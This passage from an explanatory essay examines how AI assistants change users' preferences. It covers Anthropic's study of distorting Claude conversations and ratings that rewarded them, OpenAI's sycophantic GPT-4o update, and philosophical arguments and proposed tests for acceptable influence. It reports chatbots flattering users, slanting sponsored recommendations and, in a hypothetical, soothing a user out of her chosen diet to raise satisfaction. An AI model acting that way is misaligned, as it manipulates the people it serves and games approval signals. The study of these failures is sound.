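Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence that a distortion had actually happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted or built on it. Some ended relationships or prepared public announcements. In 0.018 percent, users had taken an action that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message written by Claude and then saying "it wasn't me."

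They found no such cases for value judgments, the category closest to preferences. They warn against concluding that none occurred, because their method relies on users recognising the problem and saying so in the same conversation. Someone whose values had completely changed would have no reason to express regret, since the new values would seem like their own.

The researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had rated Claude's answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average in all three categories. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. The share fell below average only when there were signs, often including regret, that a value judgment or an action had already gone against the user's values.

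These ratings give a developer the same bad incentive as the simulated users who rewarded a chatbot for harmful encouragement. To see whether Anthropic's own training had this problem, the researchers tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training by predicting which ones people would prefer. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a distorting answer, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and selected the answer the preference model scored highest. The selected answers were about as likely to be distorting as answers chosen at random, so the preference model neither encouraged the behaviour nor reduced it.

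### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter people and agree with them too readily. People who tried the update before its release had liked it, but the company began withdrawing it three days after release. OpenAI explained that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, along with other changes, had weakened the part of the training that limited flattery.

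OpenAI changed several things at once, so the ratings may be only part of the cause. The case also provides little evidence about preferences, because nobody asked users what they wanted both before and after the update.

### Missing comparisons and company data

None of these records has a comparison group. Someone who asked Claude whether their husband was a narcissist, and then left him, might have left him anyway, or might have heard the same verdict from a friend. The potential for distortion rose during 2025, most sharply around June, soon after Anthropic released new models. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether it rose because of the new models, because people became more willing to confide in Claude, or because different people began to leave ratings. They also studied each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow one person over months. Anthropic could learn more by giving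 a random group of users a version of Claude that asks what matters to them before it offers a verdict, and surveying everyone later.

Language models also did the classifying. Claude Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's in more than 95 percent of test cases, but the scale had only four levels, and confusing "mild" with "moderate" would still count as being within one level. When it looked for users who treated Claude as their master, it also mistakenly flagged users who had told Claude to call *them* master. Wu and colleagues likewise relied on GPT-4o to judge whether a model had praised a flight or concealed its price.

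Both companies were reporting on their own products. Two of the four researchers on the Claude study work for Anthropic, and OpenAI wrote the explanation of its own failed update. Neither account flatters the company, which is some reason to trust them, but a company also decides which studies to run and publish. Anthropic has released its classification prompts, so a competitor could repeat the analysis on its own users. Outside researchers can't check the original figures, because only Anthropic has the conversations.

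## Objections to changing preferences instead of serving them

Even if an audit showed that an assistant had changed what its users want, someone would still have to explain why that was wrong, since parents, teachers and friends do the same thing and people often thank them for it. Critics can raise at least five objections, which rest on different premises, so a reply that answers one may not answer the others.

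### Autonomy

Autonomy is a person's ability to govern their own life. An objection based on it runs as follows.

1. A preference is a person's own only if it formed in a way that engaged their reasoning.
2. AI systems can change preferences in ways that bypass reasoning.
3. Replacing someone's own preferences with ones that are not their own violates their autonomy.
4. Therefore, AI systems that change preferences in these ways violate people's autonomy.

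*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. This can cost people money, but Susser and colleagues think the harm to autonomy is more fundamental.

The usual reply is that every preference has outside causes. Joan may like glass kettles because her grandmother had one, and few people come to like jazz by reasoning. If premise 1 were true, hardly any of people's preferences would be their own.

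Harry Frankfurt's account of free will suggests a way round this. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes desires for things from desires about one's own desires. The second kind includes "second-order volitions", which are desires for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. An unwilling addict craves a drug but doesn't want the craving to move him to act, so when he gives in, his will is not the will he wants. Frankfurt uses "wanton" for someone who doesn't care which of their desires they act on, and he doesn't count such a being as a person (Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, *Frankfurt's Theory*).

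If this is also the test of whether a preference is someone's own, Joan's taste for glass is hers as long as she is content to act on it, wherever it came from. But a system that can change what people want may also be able to change what they want to want. An app might turn a man into a gambler and also make him proud of it, and he would pass the test. Frankfurt seems to have seen part of this problem. In a passage quoted in Pomona College's course notes, he says that people can feel a lack of freedom even when their will matches their second-order volitions, if they know that the match is "only a happy chance". The proud gambler does not know this about himself, so Frankfurt's point does not cover him.

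John Christman therefore included a preference's history in the definition in 1991. He counts a desire as autonomous if the person did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended. The lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. The case of Joan's kettle easily meets these conditions. The biased autocomplete tool is harder to judge because most of its users denied that it had influenced them. They weren't attending to the process, and nobody knows whether they would have objected if they had noticed their opinions changing.

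Christman never required preferences to be free of outside causes, so the usual reply doesn't refute his version of premise 1. The difficulty is deciding whom to ask, because the gambler may look back on how the app changed him and say he would have let it happen, even though he would have deleted the app before the change. Christman also later replaced the condition that a person identify with a desire with the condition that they not feel alienated from it. Quante (2013) criticises that change in *Autonomous by Default*. Someone content with their changed preferences would easily meet the new condition if it were the only one.

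Sarah Buss argues against premise 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), she argues that manipulators usually leave the choice to their victim, so they don't take away autonomy. She also thinks that autonomous people would accept some manipulation, because romance often involves it. One reply is that false beliefs make people less able to achieve their chosen goals, even if they still make the choice themselves. This reply works for a buyer who has the wrong idea about a watch case, but not for the gambler, who may achieve his new goals. To object on his behalf, one has to argue that people have a claim over how their goals form, which Christman tries to capture in his definition.

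### What counts as manipulation

Premise 2 has a different weakness, because the chatbots in the persuasion experiments mostly gave people arguments, and people thought about them. Whether this counts as bypassing reason depends on how manipulation is defined, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes problems with all the main definitions.

| Manipulation is influence that | Clear example | Difficult case |
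|---|---|---|
| bypasses deliberation entirely | subliminal advertising, if it worked as people imagine | exaggeration, which the target does think about |
| remains hidden | misdirection | nagging, which is hard to miss |
| tricks someone into a faulty belief, desire or emotion | Iago making Othello jealous | peer pressure without any deception |
| applies pressure short of coercion | emotional blackmail | misdirection without any pressure |

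According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, counterexamples have seriously undermined the definitions of manipulation based on hidden influence and on bypassing reason, and the trickery definition, the most influential, fails too. In a 2025 book, Robert Noggle tries to unite trickery and pressure by defining manipulation as getting someone to make a mistake. Someone who gives in to nagging against their better judgement has made a mistake, as has someone with a false belief. Shlomo Cohen, also writing in 2025, doubts that any strict definition will work. He thinks an influence is more manipulative the more features it shares with the clearest cases. These features include exploiting a weakness and being hard to see through.

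Massimo Renzo's 2025 account fits chatbots best. He argues that manipulators use a person's reasoning rather than bypass it, by intentionally interfering with the person's efforts to respond to the reasons they have. The chatbot that praised sponsored books and described the others flatly did something like this. Its users compared the books sensibly, but they relied on descriptions the chatbot had slanted. The autonomy objection can therefore still work if premise 2 reads "bypass or exploit".

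But Renzo's account requires intention, and a system may have none. The encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries out different layouts and notifications, and keeps whichever ones lead more people to buy a product or vote for a candidate. It may end up with tactics that anyone would call manipulative if a human used them. One could say that manipulation doesn't require intention, or that these tactics only resemble manipulation. Another option is Michael Klenk's definition, which covers influence exerted without concern for whether it gives people good reasons. Responsibility could also depend on whether the designers took enough care to prevent manipulation. A company that trains a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings without checking what earns them could then be responsible for manipulation that nobody planned.

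### The moved yardstick

A company might answer the autonomy objection by pointing out that its users are more satisfied than before. The second objection is that their satisfaction doesn't show that changing their preferences was justified.

1. Satisfaction measures how well a person's situation fits what they want.
2. A system that changes what they want can raise their satisfaction without improving their situation.
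3. A measure that the system has altered cannot show that the alteration was good.
4. Therefore, greater satisfaction cannot justify changing the preference.

The thermostat assistant could eliminate dissatisfaction without changing the room's temperature. Parfit (1984) gives a more disturbing case in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*. He imagines injecting you with an addictive drug. Every morning for the rest of your life, you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he will make sure you always have one. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, but going without for more than an hour would be very painful. You will always regret becoming an addict and would rather not be one, but this wish is much weaker than the daily craving.

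Suppose the craving has a strength of 50 and the wish not to be an addict has a strength of 5. On a theory that adds up fulfilled desires and subtracts unfulfilled ones, you gain 45 points every day, so Parfit benefits you by making you an addict. He finds this implausible, since you gain only a series of desires and their fulfilment. The sum works much like the real-time objective that led to Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories.

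Parfit shows that the theory can't be fixed by ignoring desires a person would prefer not to have. Someone in great pain intensely wants to be out of that state, but would also prefer not to have this desire, because without it the state would not be painful. A theory that ignored this desire would imply that great pain can't be bad for them.

Parfit's own solution is to count only "global" preferences, which concern a whole life or part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer a life without the addiction both before and after the injection, so the injection makes your life worse. The morning cravings don't count separately, because you already took them into account when you formed that preference.

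This works because you would still regret being an addict after the injection. If the drug also made you glad to be an addict, your global preferences before and after would conflict. Another of Parfit's examples shows why being glad afterwards would not settle that conflict. He can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*. If he stays in, he will never regret it, but he might never have regretted going out either. If a lack of regret proved that a choice was the better one, each evening would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. We also need to know how the person would have felt about the alternative.

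Parfit suggests comparing the strength of the two feelings. If he would be very glad to have stayed in but only mildly glad to have gone out, then *King Lear* gives him the better evening. This is reasonable when nobody has interfered with how glad he is. But a system that can change what people want may also be able to make them enthusiastic about the change, and the comparison would then favour whichever system makes people most enthusiastic. Premise 3 applies to how strongly people want something as much as to what they want.

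Preferences can also shrink without anyone trying to shrink them. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* is about such cases, which philosophers call adaptive preferences. An employee passed over by her firm for years may come to say she never wanted promotion. She would report being satisfied in a survey, but her answer would be a poor defence of the firm. The simulated users who came to like whatever filled their feeds followed a similar rule.

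Elster contrasts adaptive preferences with character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to want what they can have. Both may produce the same preferences, but in character planning the person knows how they came about. Franklin and colleagues cite Ben Colburn's argument that this knowledge matters because people can't correctly understand why they have a preference if the process that formed it worked without their awareness. Colburn's account rules out manipulation and induced addiction but allows learning and character planning.

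Education is the best counterexample to premise 3. A girl whose parents make her practise the violin may be grateful at thirty, and most people would take her gratitude as a sign that her parents did well, even though they changed the standard by which she now judges them. If later endorsement never counted, nobody could learn that a change in their tastes had been good for them.

She and a happy addict may both feel grateful, but she remembers not caring about music, can explain what she now hears in it, and is free to stop. The encyclopedia gives the similar case of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers and makes her better at reflecting on her own life. In both cases, the change has left the person better able to judge it, so her approval is some evidence that it was good. Approval is weaker evidence when the change has dulled the person's judgement.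 Premise 3 is therefore too strong, but a satisfaction score can't supply the missing evidence, because it doesn't record whether the person's judgement has improved or worsened.

### Divided loyalty

A pension adviser's brother imports wine. Over several appointments, the adviser talks a client into a passion for wine. Everything he tells her about the wine is true, and he hides nothing about it. The client enjoys her new hobby, but she would still have a complaint if she found out about the brother.

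1. People lower their guard with an adviser because they believe the adviser is working for them.
2. An adviser who also serves someone else has a reason to change the client's aims to suit that other party.
3. It is a betrayal to use trust that someone gave for one purpose to do something else to them.
4. Therefore, an adviser who also serves another party may not use the client's trust to change her aims.

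This argument doesn't require a definition of manipulation. Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that manipulation is never wrong in itself, and that wrongful cases are wrong because they infringe some other right. For Patricia Greenspan, the wrong depends on the terms of the relationship, so an influence may be acceptable between rivals but not between a doctor and a patient. Behavioural scientists make a related distinction between nudges, which make it easier to do what is good for you, and "sludge", which serves whoever designed it. Franklin and colleagues explain that sludge discourages people from acting in their own interest or encourages them to defeat their own aims, often by making something slow or needlessly complicated.

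Defenders of sponsored assistants can reply that premise 1 isn't always true. Customers know that a shop assistant earns commission, and they don't usually feel betrayed when the assistant praises an expensive coat. If an adviser discloses both roles and the client accepts them, the adviser hasn't broken their agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues provide a framework for this reply, arguing that developers should align each AI system with standards that suit its social role and that everyone with a stake has negotiated and agreed on. Such standards might let a shopping assistant promote products but forbid a therapy chatbot from doing so.

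The reply is sound in principle, but it sets a high standard for disclosure. In the book experiment, users missed most of the favouritism even with labels, and they had agreed, at most, to look at sponsored books. Agreeing to see an advertisement is different from agreeing to let an adviser try to change your tastes.

Asking users for permission may also prove little, because an assistant that is good at persuasion might talk them into accepting its double role. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation makes a patient's consent invalid. The shop assistant's customers can tell from being in a shop what sort of advice they are getting. But someone might ask a general-purpose chatbot about kettles and, a minute later, whether to leave their husband. They can't tell from a disclosure suited to the first question whom the chatbot serves when it answers the second.

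### Unequal burden

The objections so far concern what a system does to one person. When it reconciles several people, it also decides who does the changing.

1. A system that seeks the least remaining conflict for the least effort will move most the people who are easiest to move.
2. People with little power are often the easiest to move.
3. It is unfair for these people to do most of the changing because they are easy to move.
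4. Therefore, such a system distributes the burden of agreement unfairly.

One can check premise 1 with a small calculation. Rosa wants to work 2 weekend shifts this season and her manager wants her to work 10. If dissatisfaction works as it did in the thermostat example, the best compromise leaves a total of half the square of the gap. An assistant can first persuade Rosa to accept x more shifts and the manager to accept y fewer. Persuading Rosa takes half as much effort for the same distance. If effort also rises with the square of the distance, the assistant does best by minimising

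½(8 − x − y)² + ¼x² + ½y²

The minimum is at x = 4 and y = 2, so Rosa now wants 6 shifts, the manager wants 8, and they settle on 7. A compromise between their original wishes would have been 6. Rosa works an extra weekend because she was half as hard to persuade as the manager and so moved twice as far. With other numbers, each person still moves in inverse proportion to the effort it takes to persuade them.

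For premise 2, a lack of social and political power is almost certainly one source of vulnerability to manipulation, according to the encyclopedia. Financial, social or emotional desperation may make people easier to pressure, and a lack of intellectual sophistication may make them easier to trick. Some tactics also increase the vulnerability they exploit. Someone whose partner has made her doubt her own memory will find the next attempt harder to resist. These are plausible generalisations more than measurements. But a trained system can learn to single out people who are easy to influence, as the therapy chatbot trained on simulated approval did.

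The generalisation has exceptions. Children and prisoners manipulate the people in charge of them because they have few other ways of getting what they want. A manager who loves flattery may be easier to sway than a stubborn employee with nothing to lose. If so, the assistant in the example would change the manager's preferences more than the employee's, and premise 2 would be false in that workplace.

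The best reply is that even if the objection's premises are true, compromise favours some people too. It rewards those who exaggerate, and it gives more to whoever sets the weights. It also treats adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to limited options, as if they were free choices. Suppose Rosa has never had a job with fewer than 6 weekend shifts, and has stopped wanting anything better. She tells the assistant that she wants 6, the manager says 10, and an honest compromise halfway between them gives her 8. If she still wanted 2, the same method would have given her 6, so respecting her wishes as they stand leaves her with two more shifts. A friend who encouraged her to want fewer shifts would be shaping her preferences, but would also be making the arrangement fairer.

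That friend would also create a conflict by telling Rosa that she could ask for more. A system that minimizes remaining conflict therefore has an incentive to leave her resigned. The reply shows that serving existing preferences can be unfair, but it doesn't justify a system whose aim is agreement.

Compromise has another advantage for the losing side. If Rosa works 6 weekends and still wants to work 2, she can complain, bring it up next season or look for another job. If she has come to want 6 and works 7, she has little to complain about, and the manager sees a nearly satisfied employee. Critics of consensus as a goal for AI mediators have a similar worry about political minorities.

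But someone who gives way has not necessarily been wronged. The encyclopedia reports Sarah Skwire's warning that people can use talk of manipulation to dismiss the choices of those outside the elite. Rosa may want more weekend shifts because she needs the money, and an observer who blames the assistant for her decision would take her less seriously than the assistant did.

### Scale

An AI assistant with a slight bias toward thrillers could recommend them to a hundred million people on the same day, whereas a man who persuades all his friends to read thrillers affects perhaps a dozen people, whose other friends recommend other books.

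1. A single system that influences many people tends to move them in the same direction.
2. Moving many people in the same direction reduces the variety of what people want and think.
3. That variety is valuable to a society.
4. Therefore, influence by one system on many people does a harm that the same influence on one person would not.

This objection can hold even if every user has agreed to the influence and the system has used only honest arguments. The group can lose something even though no individual has been wronged, just as a lake can run out of fish when each angler takes a reasonable number.

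*Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* gives a reason to expect the loss. A system that must predict what people want can improve by learning more about them or by making them easier to predict. Without any ill will, an assistant might improve its predictions by gradually narrowing a user's tastes until they always ask for a burger and fries. The essay borrows "performative power" from Hardt and colleagues, who use it to measure how far a company can change a population's behaviour through its algorithm. It also cites studies in which recommenders favoured items that were already popular, which made their recommendations less diverse.

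One of the researchers behind the simulated recommender with a penalty on preference shifts points out in a comment on the essay that many recommenders look for the item a user is most likely to click next, and don't plan how to change anyone. Clickbait may win the next click while making the reader less predictable. A system could even gain by making people fickle, as long as they switched among things that earn it a high reward. The commenter accepts that recommendations become more uniform in practice, but considers this mostly a side effect. The essay's author largely agrees, and adds that some of the pressure comes from the commercial setting and not from prediction alone.

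It matters to an engineer whether a system has an incentive to make people's preferences more uniform or does so as a side effect. The engineer could remove an incentive by changing the system's objective, but would have to find a side effect by measuring it. The distinction matters less for the objection, which is to the uniformity itself, even if it arises by accident.

A more serious problem with premise 1 is that a personalised system can send different people in different directions. In a simulation by Tomašev and colleagues, personal assistants made neighbours slower to agree. But personalisation doesn't guarantee variety. A recommender that sorts its users into two hostile camps makes them less alike overall, but it may also eliminate a dozen positions that belonged to neither camp.

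Premise 3 is also too general. A society is better off if fewer people enjoy cruelty, even though it loses some variety. There is also no reason to regret agreement that comes from people seeing the same good evidence. The objection is most convincing for tastes and open questions. If a single system nudges almost everybody towards the same wrong answer, few people will be inclined to notice the mistake.

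### The case for shaping preferences

Anyone who builds an assistant has to influence people somehow. A doctor who describes an operation must mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and a cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level. Some defenders of nudges conclude that making these choices deliberately can't be manipulative, since some choice is unavoidable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example to answer the argument that influence is unavoidable. Jones, on his way to a job interview, can't help bumping into other passengers on a crowded subway train. He then deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was unavoidable doesn't excuse this bump. Assistants likewise can't avoid influencing people, but any particular influence still needs its own justification. Unintended bumps also tend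 to be small and go in all directions, whereas deliberate ones can all push the same way.

The unavoidability argument does show, more modestly, that a developer can't claim to be neutral by leaving the layout as it is, because the existing layout influences people too. The developer has to justify any choice of layout, including keeping the existing one. Sometimes a less directed option is available, such as showing the books in random order.

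A second argument for shaping preferences is that some seem not worth serving. Parfit discusses a man, first imagined by John Rawls, who could make great progress in useful mathematics but prefers to count the blades of grass on lawns. He also imagines someone who, knowing all the alternatives, would most like to spend his life causing as much pain as he can without being caught. If the best life for people is the one they would prefer once they knew the facts, then this is the best life for him. Parfit notes that Henry Sidgwick rejected such a theory and held that what is good for someone is what they would desire if their desires were "in harmony with reason". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI alignment, where the standard theory of rational choice sets no standard for which preferences are acceptable.

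These cases show that an assistant shouldn't always serve preferences as it finds them, but they don't yet show that it should change them. An assistant can refuse to help the sadist without trying to change his desires. Similarly, in the encyclopedia's example of justified manipulation, an interrogator tricks a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Most people would approve, but he only needs her to talk, and she can do that while still wanting the bomb to explode.

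Even then, many philosophers think the trickery counts against what he did, although the lives he saved count for more. If they are right, he ought to use an honest method whenever one would work equally well. Others hold that manipulation is only presumed wrong, and that in some settings, such as a bluff in a card game, nothing counts against it. Cohen argues that manipulation is not even typically bad, because so much of it consists of small kindnesses, like putting a nervous guest at ease. An assistant that calms an anxious user before discussing her debts would be doing something similar. The example is persuasive, but it involves only a passing mood, and changing what she wants from life would need a stronger justification.

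Ill-informed preferences often need less intervention than cruel ones. If Joan wants the steel kettle only because she doesn't know its lid leaks, telling her is enough, and nobody has to change what she wants from a kettle. Some theorists would go further and serve the preferences people would have with full information, no pressure and plenty of time to think. Franklin and colleagues object that these conditions are themselves a matter of preference. Some people feel that they discover what they really want in emotional moments, and they might not accept what a calmer version of themselves would choose.

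A designer could instead appeal to what Parfit calls an objective list theory, on which some things, such as knowledge or developing one's abilities, are good for people whether or not they want them. This gives a designer the most room to improve people's preferences, but Parfit's examples of what such a theory might count as bad include being deceived, being manipulated and losing one's liberty. So even a designer who knew what was good for everybody would have to count the method as a harm.

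The case for changing people's preferences is strongest when they ask for it. Some smokers want to stop wanting cigarettes, and Franklin and colleagues mention people who wish they didn't have racist or sexist instincts. An assistant that refused to help in order to respect what people want would be ignoring their wish to change. Neither Frankfurt nor Christman gives any reason to object, since the person endorses the change and is aware of it as it happens.

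Manipulation can be objectionable even when it helps someone towards a goal they have chosen. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and her friend Irving manipulates her into staying away. He is supporting her decision and may be right to manipulate her, but an honest way would have been better. Renzo's explanation is that Irving cares about Tonya's happiness but doesn't treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

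A smoker's assistant is in a better position than Irving, because the smoker has asked for its help. But if he asked for a reminder every morning, he did not agree to be told invented stories about his lungs. He can also withdraw the request. If he writes one night that he would rather keep smoking, he may have changed his mind or may just want a cigarette, and the message could look the same either way.

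## Proposed tests for acceptable influence

The smoker's late-night message resembles a case from Carroll and colleagues. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order her fast food.

In a second version, a developer has trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. The assistant learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it, but this outcome would have horrified her when she made the original request.

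Researchers have suggested several ways to tell acceptable from unacceptable influence. Two more cases help to compare them. In the first, five neighbours use an AI mediator to decide whether to close their street to cars. One of them, Nadia, opposes the closure at first, but after two rounds of statements and votes, all five want it. In the second, a manufacturer pays Joan's shopping assistant to promote glass kettles, and the promotions are labelled as paid. The assistant never lies, but it makes steel kettles sound dull. After a few months, Joan wants everything in her kitchen to be glass.

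### Consent through meta-preferences

Franklin and colleagues don't state a formal test, but they say one would have to cover how a change happens as well as its result, because a good result doesn't always justify the method. This suggests a rule that a system may change a person's preference only if that person has a meta-preference in favour of both the new preference and the way it comes about.

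To apply the rule, a designer would have to ask people in advance what sort of person they want to be and which methods of influence they accept, and would need to know how strongly they hold these views. The designer could then do what Franklin and colleagues, citing Cass Sunstein, call a sludge audit: list the features of the system that change behaviour or preferences, and remove those that people object to.

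The main problem is that people have no meta-preference about most of the ways they might change. Joan has never considered whether she would like to become someone who cares about glass. If her silence counts as consent, almost any change is acceptable, but if it counts as refusal, the assistant can't even introduce her to a new author. Asking her may not help much, because people settle conflicts between their own preferences differently depending on how someone presents the issue. A persuasive system could also change the meta-preference first, as the app did when it made a man proud of his gambling.

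### A process the person can steer

Ammann's test judges only how a person's values changed, not what they end up wanting. In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, a value change is illegitimate if the person can't determine it for themselves and correct its course, or if something significantly impedes their ability to do so. A woman who takes up the cello in the hope of learning to love it passes easily, because she chose to start, knows she is trying to change what she loves, and can stop after any lesson.

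A designer would need to find out whether users knew they were changing, whether they could slow, stop or redirect the change, and how much effort that would take. An experiment could help answer some of these questions. Halfway through, researchers could tell a random group of shoppers that their tastes were moving towards glass and offer them an assistant without a sponsor. If many of them switched, they probably hadn't been in control before. If few did, the result would be harder to interpret, because those who stayed might be happy with the change or might already be too attached to glass to want to reverse it.

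This test has no clear threshold. A feed full of cookery videos interferes with self-determination more than a friend's suggestion does, but less than threats would. The designer has to decide what counts as interfering "significantly".

In a reply to Ammann's essay, one of the researchers behind the simulated recommender argues that even a company that wanted exactly what its users want would struggle to specify which changes are legitimate. If it got the specification wrong, its system could learn to cause illegitimate changes because they scored well. The researcher suggests falling back on the preferences people would have had without the system, which would at least limit how bad the results could be.

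The test also works poorly for people who want to give up their ability to change course, which is what Alice asked the assistant to help her do.

### Endorsement before and after the change

Kanwal and Tran propose a limit on regret. Let τ be everything that happens during the interaction, and let θ_T be the person's preferences at its end, time T. D(τ; θ_T) measures how dissatisfied they are when they look back. It is high if they would have preferred some alternative that was readily available. A system passes if

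D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where ε is the amount of regret the designer will tolerate. The assistant that soothed Alice passes, because she regrets nothing. One can close this gap by adding the same condition for her initial preferences, θ₀:

D(τ; θ₀) ≤ ε and D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

The soothing assistant now fails the test. This version is less strict than unambiguous desirability because only the person's actual starting point and end point count. Unambiguous desirability requires the person's approval in every state they could reach.

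A designer would have to describe the likely outcome to people in advance, ask whether they would accept it, and ask again once they know what the system did. Asking in advance is hard because designers often don't know where months of conversation will lead. The later answer depends on when the designer asks. For example, Alice may be happy with her burger on Friday but regret it at her next check-up. Kanwal and Tran chose a single end point for simplicity, and they mention requiring endorsement over a longer period as an alternative.

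The two-sided version can also block changes people would be very glad they made. Someone who values a child-free life may adopt a child and always be grateful for it, even though their earlier self would have said no. Pettigrew faced this decision himself and discusses it in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*. He proposes that a person in this position should think of themselves as a collective of earlier and later selves with different values. No self then has an automatic veto, but somebody has to decide how much each one counts.

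### A limit on the size and speed of influence

Kanwal and Tran also propose limiting how far a system may move people from a baseline, whichever direction it moves them in. Let π be the system's policy, π₀ the baseline policy, θ_t the person's preferences at step t, and d a measure of distance. The system's influence at step t is

Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π₀])

where E is the expected value. The policy is acceptable only if

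Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

and

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t.

B is a budget for the whole interaction. Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits how far the person is from the baseline at any moment. Suppose δ_max is 4 points and the person would have stayed at 0 without the system. A system meets this condition whether it moves them to 4 overnight or over a year. It could also move them from 4 to −4 in a single step. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare how much the person changes in each step with how much they would have changed in that step under the baseline.

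A lasting change also uses up more of the budget at every step, so a permanent shift of half a point exhausts a budget of 30 after 60 steps. The rule would therefore eventually forbid any permanent change, however small, unless the developer let B grow over time.

Both flaws look fixable, and the test can detect slow changes that nobody planned. Suppose an assistant moves its users by 0.01 points a day. No single conversation would look suspicious, but after 100 days the users would be one point from the baseline, and the daily gaps would add up to 50.5.

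Measuring this requires a comparison group that uses the baseline system or no system. Nobody can observe θ directly, so Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing how people act in a fixed situation. For example, a company could give both groups the same ten shopping choices every month. The right baseline depends on the setting. For a teaching system, it might be a human tutor.

The most serious weakness is that distance doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Getting a smoker to quit may use as much of the budget as getting a non-smoker to start. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparing people with how they would develop without intervention isn't enough when that development already involves addiction, discrimination or violence.

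They therefore combine the limit with other constraints. One concerns factual beliefs that influence what people want. For each such belief b, the expected error must not grow:

E[error(b at step t + 1)] ≤ error(b at step t)

The assistant would fail this constraint if it gave Joan false ideas about steel kettles, even if her tastes barely changed. The constraint applies only to facts, and Kanwal and Tran advise caution where reliable evidence is scarce.

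### Norms for the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would judge an AI system by standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects have agreed on, because they think preferences are the wrong target. Influence would then be acceptable if those standards allow it.

For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest starting from the idea of a good assistant, which doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. When two options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice and stays neutral about which is best. It recognises that someone's values can matter more than a passing request, and lets those values grow without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it may refuse to help a user harm someone.

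A designer would need to write these standards down, check the assistant's behaviour against them, and record who agreed to them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like the first two steps. The people who rate a chatbot's answers during training usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they personally want it.

Agreement can mean more than a majority vote. Most users might enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think one could justify giving copyright holders a veto. They also mention giving more say to the people a possible harm would affect most directly. By the same reasoning, shoppers might get a veto over how a sponsored assistant may influence them, even if sellers and platforms outnumber them in negotiations.

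The standards rely on the distinction that a test is supposed to provide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, citing Ammann, say that a good assistant allows values to change in "normatively acceptable" ways. Elsewhere, they admit that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. Their approach is more useful for deciding who should make that distinction. But the people negotiating may have spent years using the systems they are writing rules for.

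### Verdicts on the three cases

The table applies each test to an assistant that refuses Alice's fast-food order, the neighbours' mediator and Joan's shopping assistant.

| Test | Alice's order refused | Neighbours agree | Joan comes to want glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent through meta-preferences | Acceptable if she still wants help resisting temptation | Unclear, because they agreed to look for common ground, not to change their minds | Unacceptable, because she agreed only to see promotions |
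| A process the person can steer | Unacceptable if she can't cancel the arrangement | Acceptable if everyone could object and withdraw | Unacceptable if she didn't notice the slant |
| Endorsement before and after | Fails now, but may pass if she is later glad | Passes if Nadia would have accepted this beforehand and still does | Fails if she would have refused beforehand, even if she is happy now |
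| Limit on influence | Acceptable if the effect on her stays within the limits | Acceptable if the shift is small | Acceptable if the shift is small |
| Norms for the role | Acceptable for a diet coach, doubtful for a general assistant | Acceptable if the agreed role includes changing minds by fair means | Open promotion may be acceptable, but hidden slanting probably isn't |

The tests produce different results for Alice partly because they prioritize different moments. The consent test depends on what she said at the start, while the process test depends on whether she can still change her mind. The limit on influence compares her with an Alice who has no assistant and may already have gone back to fast food. If so, refusing the order keeps the real Alice away from that baseline, so a designer who used only this test would have a reason to make the assistant give in, even if she had asked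 it not to.

A better arrangement might be to let Alice cancel the diet at any time with a day's notice. She could agree to this in advance, so it would respect her meta-preference. The delay would also help to distinguish a change of mind from a craving. It wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks adults should always be able to order what they want, but it would restrict her much less than a permanent refusal.

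The soothing assistant is an easier case. Alice wanted help with her diet and had no say in how the assistant weakened her resolve, so the assistant fails the consent and process tests. It also fails the two-sided endorsement test and hardly fits the role of someone she asked to protect her health. The limit on influence would rule it out if the change were large enough. The only test it clearly passes is endorsement after the fact.

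In the neighbours' case, whether the influence is acceptable depends mostly on facts that nobody has collected. The experiments with the Habermas Machine measured opinions before and after, but not whether participants would have agreed beforehand to a change of mind. The average shift was small enough to satisfy a generous limit, but it is little guide to how much any one dissenter gave up. A designer could ask people like Nadia beforehand what would count as a good reason to change their minds, and ask afterwards whether they had found one.

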